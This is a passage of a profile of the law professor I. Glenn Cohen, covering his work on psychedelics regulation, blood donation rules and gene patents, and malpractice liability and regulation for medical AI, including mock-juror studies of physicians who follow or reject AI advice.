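The center's Project on Psychedelics Law and Regulation began in June 2021, with Cohen as principal investigator and the legal scholar Mason Marks as its leader. Federal law has banned most psychedelics since the 1970s, but the FDA gave "breakthrough therapy" status to MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2017 and to psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, for depression in 2018. This status speeds up development of a promising drug but does not allow doctors to prescribe it.

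Psilocybin Alpha's *Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center Launches Research Initiative on Psychedelics* lists five subjects for the project: the ethics of research and treatment, patents, federal research funding, access to treatment, and the healing of trauma. These subjects raise unusual legal questions. For instance, a company might try to patent a use of a mushroom that Indigenous communities have known about for centuries. The FDA regulates drugs but not psychotherapy, which makes it hard to evaluate a treatment that combines the two. In August 2024 the agency declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another trial.

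The first grant came from the Saisei Foundation, with money from the podcaster Tim Ferriss and the software entrepreneur Matt Mullenweg. The Gracias Family Foundation added a gift in October 2023. Ferriss has paid for psychedelics research elsewhere and clearly hopes the drugs will work, so it is reassuring that the center's blog ran a series called "Correcting the Hype". The project's members have published in *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and several law reviews. In 2024 they held a conference and a summer course and had a contract for a book based on the conference.

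In a 2025 interview for The Hastings Center's *Bioethics Chats*, Cohen said that Americans disagree about psychedelics, but not along party lines. He had met as many interested Republicans as Democrats. Some veterans want the drugs because nothing else has helped them, while other people want to start drug companies or grow mushrooms in their backyards. He opposed requiring therapists to take psychedelics as part of their training, but thought that programs might allow it while researchers collect data on whether it helps.

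### Blood donation, gene patents and advice to government

In the 1980s, early in the AIDS epidemic, the FDA banned blood donations from any man who had had sex with another man since 1977. Cohen, Jeremy Feigenbaum and Eli Adashi argued against this lifetime ban in *JAMA* in July 2014, and Cohen also argued against it in a *New York Times* op-ed. By then blood banks could detect HIV within weeks of infection. The rules were also inconsistent, since a man who had sex with a woman he knew had HIV had to wait only a year to donate.

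The FDA announced in December 2014 that it would replace the ban with a one-year wait, and it did so a year later. It cut the wait to three months in 2020. In 2023 it dropped the special rule for gay and bisexual men and began asking all donors the same questions about recent sexual behavior.

Cohen told The Practice that the Obama administration changed its position partly because of "these kinds of interventions". The timing is consistent with his claim, but the change was under way before the article. A federal advisory committee had called the policy "suboptimal" in 2010 and asked for more research, and the American Medical Association publicly opposed the ban in 2013. In explaining its decision, the FDA relied on scientific studies, including evidence from Australia that a one-year wait had not made the blood supply less safe. Cohen's article may have added to the pressure, but there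 is no good evidence that the FDA would have acted differently without it.

Cohen helped write an amicus brief for the geneticist Eric Lander in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Myriad held patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, that can greatly raise the risk of breast cancer when they carry harmful mutations. Nobody can patent a product of nature, but a lower court had upheld the patents on the ground that DNA isolated from the body is a different molecule from anything found in it. Lander argued that this was a scientific mistake, because chromosomes constantly break apart in the body and loose fragments of these genes turn up in the blood.

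Harvard Law School notes that the justices discussed the brief extensively at oral argument. They then ruled unanimously that Myriad could not patent the isolated genes but could patent a synthetic form of DNA. However, the Court mainly reasoned that separating a gene from the material around it is not invention. That would be true even if no loose fragments existed, so the brief probably made the decision easier without determining it.

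Cohen has more recently helped with amicus briefs about mifepristone, a drug used for abortion. In the best-known case, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules because the doctors who sued had not shown that the rules injured them. The Court therefore did not decide whether the FDA had acted lawfully.

According to his profile, Cohen also advised Vice President Kamala Harris on reproductive rights and testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on genetic privacy, but the profile doesn't include dates or his recommendations. He probably testified at the committee's June 2025 hearing on the bankruptcy of 23andMe, which sold DNA tests by mail and held genetic data from about 15 million customers. The main federal medical privacy law covers doctors and insurers but usually not companies like 23andMe, so customers had to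 worry about who would buy their data.

### Honors and company consulting

Cohen won two research awards in 2012, shortly before he got tenure. One was the Greenwall Foundation's Faculty Scholar in Bioethics award, which lasts three years and went to only two junior professors that year. He now sits on the program's committee. The other was a 2012–2013 fellowship at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, which gives scholars and artists a year to work on a project.

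The Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation, a Canadian charity that supports doctoral students and pairs them with mentors, named Cohen a fellow in 2020. He is also a fellow of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute that elects fellows for their contributions to the field. In 2024 he joined the National Academy of Medicine, whose members elect about 100 new ones each year. Membership is one of the highest honors in American medicine, and most members are doctors or scientists. Cohen said in the Greenwall Foundation's *I. Glenn Cohen, JD* that for him, as the child of parents who never finished high school, "just being a professor feels huge".

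Cohen has also advised companies on bioethics, including the drugmakers Bayer and Otsuka and the gene-sequencing company Illumina. His work for Otsuka concerned Abilify MyCite, a psychiatric drug with a sensor in the pill that records when the patient takes it. He discloses these ties, and unlike a team doctor he has no patients whose care could suffer. But he writes about digital health and genetic privacy, where these companies have a lot at stake. By the reasoning he applied to football, his good intentions would not rule out a conflict of interest.

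## How Cohen came to write on health AI

In 2014 Cohen and four coauthors published *The Legal And Ethical Concerns That Arise From Using Complex Predictive Analytics* in the journal *Health Affairs*. It examined the problems that hospitals would face with predictive analytics, algorithms that forecast events such as a cardiac arrest from health records in real time. Cohen's later work on health AI grew out of this article. Ruben Amarasingham and two of the other coauthors worked at PCCI, a nonprofit in Dallas. The fourth, Bernard Lo, was president of the Greenwall Foundation, which had given Cohen its award for junior bioethics professors two years earlier. Lo may have introduced them, but Cohen doesn't explain in his slides or his blog post on the article how the five came together.

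Their main example was a doctor deciding whether to move a patient with moderate organ dysfunction to intensive care. Estimating the patient's risk of cardiac arrest takes hours, and the estimate isn't very accurate. Cohen and colleagues imagined a model that recalculates this risk every second for each of a thousand patients and identifies those whom intensive care would help most. Identifying them is difficult because the patients most likely to die aren't always the ones intensive care would save.

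They divided the life of such a model into four phases:

1. **Acquiring data.** Developers need patients' records. They have to decide whether to ask for consent, and whether they can really hide who the patients are.
2. **Building and validating the model.** Somebody must decide how accurate is accurate enough. Doctors may not trust a model whose workings are secret, but developers don't want competitors to copy it.
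3. **Testing it in real settings.** A hospital has to decide whether to tell patients that it is using the model on them, and whether a high score should trigger treatment unless someone objects.
4. **Wider use.** A hospital that supplied data may not be able to afford the finished product. One possible answer is a license fee that varies from buyer to buyer.

In the abstract reproduced in Cohen's post *Big Data, Predictive Analytics, Health Care, Law, and Ethics*, the authors recommend letting developers use existing patient data without explicit consent if they follow the federal rules on research and medical privacy. There is a good practical case for this. Asking millions of former patients would be slow, and those who replied would probably differ from those who didn't, so the model might work worse for people who hadn't replied. But without being asked, people contribute to a product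 without knowing it. The authors also want developers to include patients in governance from the earliest phases, which gives patients as a group some influence but doesn't help a person who would have refused consent.

*Consensus Statement on Electronic Health Predictive Analytics* (Amarasingham, Audet and colleagues, 2016) called for a systematic framework to guide the field. Cohen and his four co-authors on the 2014 article were among the 17 people who signed it.

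### Lessons from the police

Legal scholars had by then written much more about predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. In *Cops, Docs, and Code* (2017), Cohen and Harry Graver, then a Harvard law student, looked for lessons that doctors and police could take from each other.

They found that bad data hurts minorities in both policing and medicine, but in opposite ways. In policing, the fear is that software will send too many officers to minority neighborhoods. In medicine, people who can't get care leave few records, so a model trained on those records may serve them worse.

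Cohen and Graver also asked whether doctors owe patients a reason for their recommendations. Suppose a woman with breast cancer asks why her doctor recommends a radical mastectomy, and he answers that an algorithm examined 10,000 variables in her record. The algorithm's analysis may be better evidence than his training and the limited number of patients he has seen, but she might not accept it as an explanation. Her claim to a reason is stronger than a citizen's claim to know how a police department chooses its tactics, because her doctor has a personal duty to her.

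Most scholars thought that a police officer could treat a computer's prediction as one ground for stopping someone, but not as the only one. Cohen and Graver suggested that hospitals set similar rules in advance for how doctors use predictions, then check how well the models and the rules worked. They thought it mattered more who understands whether an algorithm works than who understands how it works, noting that the average physician couldn't explain exactly how an MRI machine works either.

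### PMAIL and its funding

The Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law (PMAIL) began in early 2018, led by Cohen. The Petrie-Flom Center runs it with CeBIL, a University of Copenhagen center for biomedical innovation law. Cohen told Harvard Law Today, the law school's news site, that CeBIL and the project's funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had approached the Petrie-Flom Center. They wanted an American team, and Cohen's earlier articles presumably helped make his center the obvious choice.

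PMAIL's original subject was "black-box" medicine. An ordinary hospital risk score adds up a handful of measurements, and a doctor can check the sum. A machine-learning model may combine thousands. It is a black box if nobody can follow how it learned its rule, or if the relationships it found are too complex for a person to grasp. A company can also keep a simple formula secret, but that is a separate problem. Cohen compared the goal to the way Netflix matches films to each viewer, with doctors matching treatments to each patient, and warned that some of these models might contain errors that lead to worse care.

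He also worried that companies had too little reason to share data or improve their algorithms, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions had weakened patent protection. One of the decisions he named was *Myriad*, the gene-patent case in which he had helped write an amicus brief.

In November 2023 the Petrie-Flom Center announced a second five-year grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The new grant also covers genetic risk scores and quantum computing. The foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, one of the world's largest producers of insulin. The Petrie-Flom Center's project page, *The Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law (PMAIL/Inter-CeBIL)*, includes software that recommends insulin doses as an example of black-box medicine. Cohen and his co-authors disclose the funding and describe the research program as scientifically independent, but the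 money raises the same concern as his company consulting.

### Why malpractice law favors ordinary treatment

The project's best-known argument is in a two-page *JAMA* article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), which examines when a doctor who uses AI could lose a malpractice suit. Nicholson Price was a former Petrie-Flom academic fellow, and Sara Gerke was Cohen's postdoctoral researcher.

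A patient who sues has to show an injury and also that the physician fell below the standard of care, the conduct expected of a competent physician. Suppose there is a standard chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, and an AI system recommends either that dose or a much higher one. Its advice may be right or wrong for this patient, and the physician may follow or reject it. If one of the two doses is right and the other harmful, there are eight cases:

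| AI recommends | Advice is | Physician | Patient injured? | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
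| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |

A physician who gives the standard dose is never liable, whatever the AI recommended. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of every 100 cases in which it recommends an unusual dose. Over 100 such cases, physicians who always reject its advice will injure 90 patients and lose no lawsuits, while those who always follow it will injure ten patients and could lose ten lawsuits.

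MedTech Dive reported at the time that the authors feared physicians would use AI only to confirm what they already meant to do, wasting it where it could improve on their judgment. They expected the problem to shrink if using AI became part of the standard of care. Cohen's favorite comparison is medical imaging. MRI scans were not standard care at first, but now a doctor who fails to order one may be negligent. He told Harvard Law Today in about 2025 that such changes tend to be slow.

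### What mock jurors think

The table describes legal doctrine, but in the United States a jury often decides whether a physician acted reasonably. Cohen had reason to suspect that jurors would reach different conclusions, because he and Graver had cited earlier research suggesting that jurors are easier on doctors who follow a computerized decision aid.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the chemotherapy example on a nationally representative sample of American adults in March 2020. Each person read one of four stories in which the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded about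 a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. They got similar results with everyone included.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Their final samples were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at four German academic hospitals. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings were:

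| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

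In both 2020 and 2023, the Americans rated the physician who rejected unusual advice clearly lower than the one who accepted standard advice, although both gave the standard dose. This suggests they weren't judging physicians only by the standard of care. In 2020 they even preferred the physician who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice to the one who rejected that advice. By 2023 that preference had mostly gone, and the remaining gap of 0.13 was not statistically significant. The newer data therefore show that rejecting unusual advice gives a physician little protection, but they don't show that following it protects a physician.

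One limitation of the design is that the patient always came to harm, so the AI was always wrong when the physician accepted its advice and always right when the physician rejected it. Participants may have been punishing physicians for rejecting advice that turned out to be correct, which isn't quite the same as wanting them to follow AI.

Studies of radiologists share this feature and find a stronger effect. In an experiment with more than 1,300 people, a team led by Michael Bernstein found that participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had caught it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported that telling participants how often the AI made mistakes reduced the effect.

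The group's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a case in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed that AI has flagged, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. Nearly 300 mock jurors took part. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75% found the radiologist at fault. When the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result, 53% did, though the mistake was the same. Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time hospitals hope AI will save.

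Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists now have reason to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then get scans and tests they may not need. Cohen and his co-authors had feared nearly the opposite, that doctors would ignore good advice.

Both could be right about different kinds of medicine. Chemotherapy has a standard dose, and if a physician indisputably gave it, a judge can end the case before a jury hears it. A radiologist reading a scan has no such number to follow and has to look carefully, and the AI's flag is evidence that there was something to see. The 2019 argument is therefore probably strongest for drug doses and other treatments with clear guidelines, and weakest for imaging, where doctors already use a lot of AI.

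Real cases can't resolve the question yet. Cohen has said there are "shockingly few" malpractice cases involving AI, and that insurers tell him they see very few claims. Most malpractice cases also settle, although lawyers negotiate with a likely jury verdict in mind.

### Who should pay

Cohen has since become more interested in hospitals and developers than in individual doctors. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2024) proposed enterprise liability, which would make a hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system. They did so partly because medical AI can work well in one place and badly in another. A hospital is well placed to notice this because it can track how the AI performs on its own patients.

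A hospital can do that only if it has the necessary information, so Price and Cohen added that liability should shift from the hospital to the developer if the developer keeps that information secret. Companies could still protect their trade secrets, but they would have to pay for the injuries that secrecy made harder to prevent.

The proposal is in tension with another of Cohen's concerns. In a 2025 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Examining the Evolving Landscape of Medical AI*, he noted that leading academic hospitals can evaluate AI properly but many other facilities can't afford to. Those facilities would face the same liability with less ability to avoid it. Some might decide not to use AI, and their patients are often the ones with the least access to specialists. Shared testing services, which Cohen mentions, would help.

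Enterprise liability also still requires the patient to prove negligence. Cohen has "mused" about replacing lawsuits with a fund like those for vaccine injuries and workplace accidents. AI makers would pay into it, and patients could collect without showing that anybody was at fault. He thinks this might suit medical AI because negligence and causation are so hard and expensive to prove. But a no-fault fund would remove only the need to prove negligence. Someone would still have to decide whether the AI or the disease caused the injury. And unless companies with worse records paid more, the fund would give them little reason to improve.

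### Note-taking, chatbots and automatic renewals

Liability matters more because the FDA never reviews most medical AI. Cohen blames the limits Congress put on the agency's authority in the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) and the FDA's choices about how to use the authority it has. Software inside electronic health records often goes unreviewed. He objects that review depends on whether a product counts as a "device" when it should depend on how dangerous the product is. The FDA also clears some products because they resemble an earlier device, which may have little to do with the new one. Still, he doesn't assume that more FDA review is the answer. The agency doesn't approve new surgical techniques either, and for those medicine relies on licensing, lawsuits and hospitals' own checks.

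States could fill some of the gap. Cohen, who warned that he was "shooting from the hip", thought the main drawback was that a company might face conflicting state rules. But software can detect where it is running and adjust, which a physical product can't easily do.

AI scribes, a common tool outside FDA review, record a visit and draft the doctor's notes. Cohen wrote about them in 2025 with Julie Ritzman and Richard Cahill. A scribe might turn 0.5 milligrams of a drug into 5, or add something that nobody said. The doctor is supposed to catch these errors, but people tend to check less carefully as they get used to a machine. Many places also require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording. But Cohen also compares scribes with the alternative, a tired doctor typing instead of looking at the patient.

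He also sees a problem for later lawsuits. A single visit can leave a recording, an AI summary and the doctor's signed note, and the three may differ. Cohen advises hospitals to treat the unsigned versions as drafts and to adopt a policy, long before anyone sues, on when to destroy them. This is sensible advice for a hospital but less good for an injured patient, whose best evidence of a mistake in the notes may be the recording.

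Patients now also give health information directly to chatbots, the subject of a June 2026 *JAMA* article by Ifeoma Ajunwa, Ravi Parikh and Cohen. Cohen explained in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that people who share their medical records with AI can expose themselves to new risks. HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, usually didn't cover 23andMe. Hospitals can buy a closed version of a chatbot that doesn't send staff questions back to its maker, but if it is too awkward to use, doctors will use their phones instead.

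In April 2026, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a Utah pilot program in which an autonomous AI system handles prescription renewals. The eight cases from 2019 all assume that a physician accepts or rejects the AI's advice. When the system acts by itself, no physician makes that decision, so there is a stronger case for holding the hospital or the developer responsible.

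Cohen, Price, Gerke and three others are now organizing the Petrie-Flom Center's 2027 conference, which is on generative AI in health care. According to the center's *Call for Abstracts* (2026), the organizers want papers on questions such as who should oversee these tools and who is responsible when they fail, but not on existential risk or the safety of frontier models. This matches Cohen's own work, which is mostly about what happens to patients when hospitals, companies or patients themselves use AI.

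Cohen is fairly optimistic about medical AI. Even the best doctors see a limited number of patients and can read only a small share of the research, while AI can draw on far more of both. He likes to tell audiences that medical AI makes errors, explains itself badly and is "a little bit racist", then adds that the same is true of their physician. He wants to know which combination of physician and AI works best.

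Cohen worries most about financial incentives. He considers bringing decent care to places with few doctors one of the most valuable things AI could do, but companies may earn more by making excellent American specialists slightly better. Government could help by funding tools for these places or paying for their use, though he is "not that optimistic" about it.
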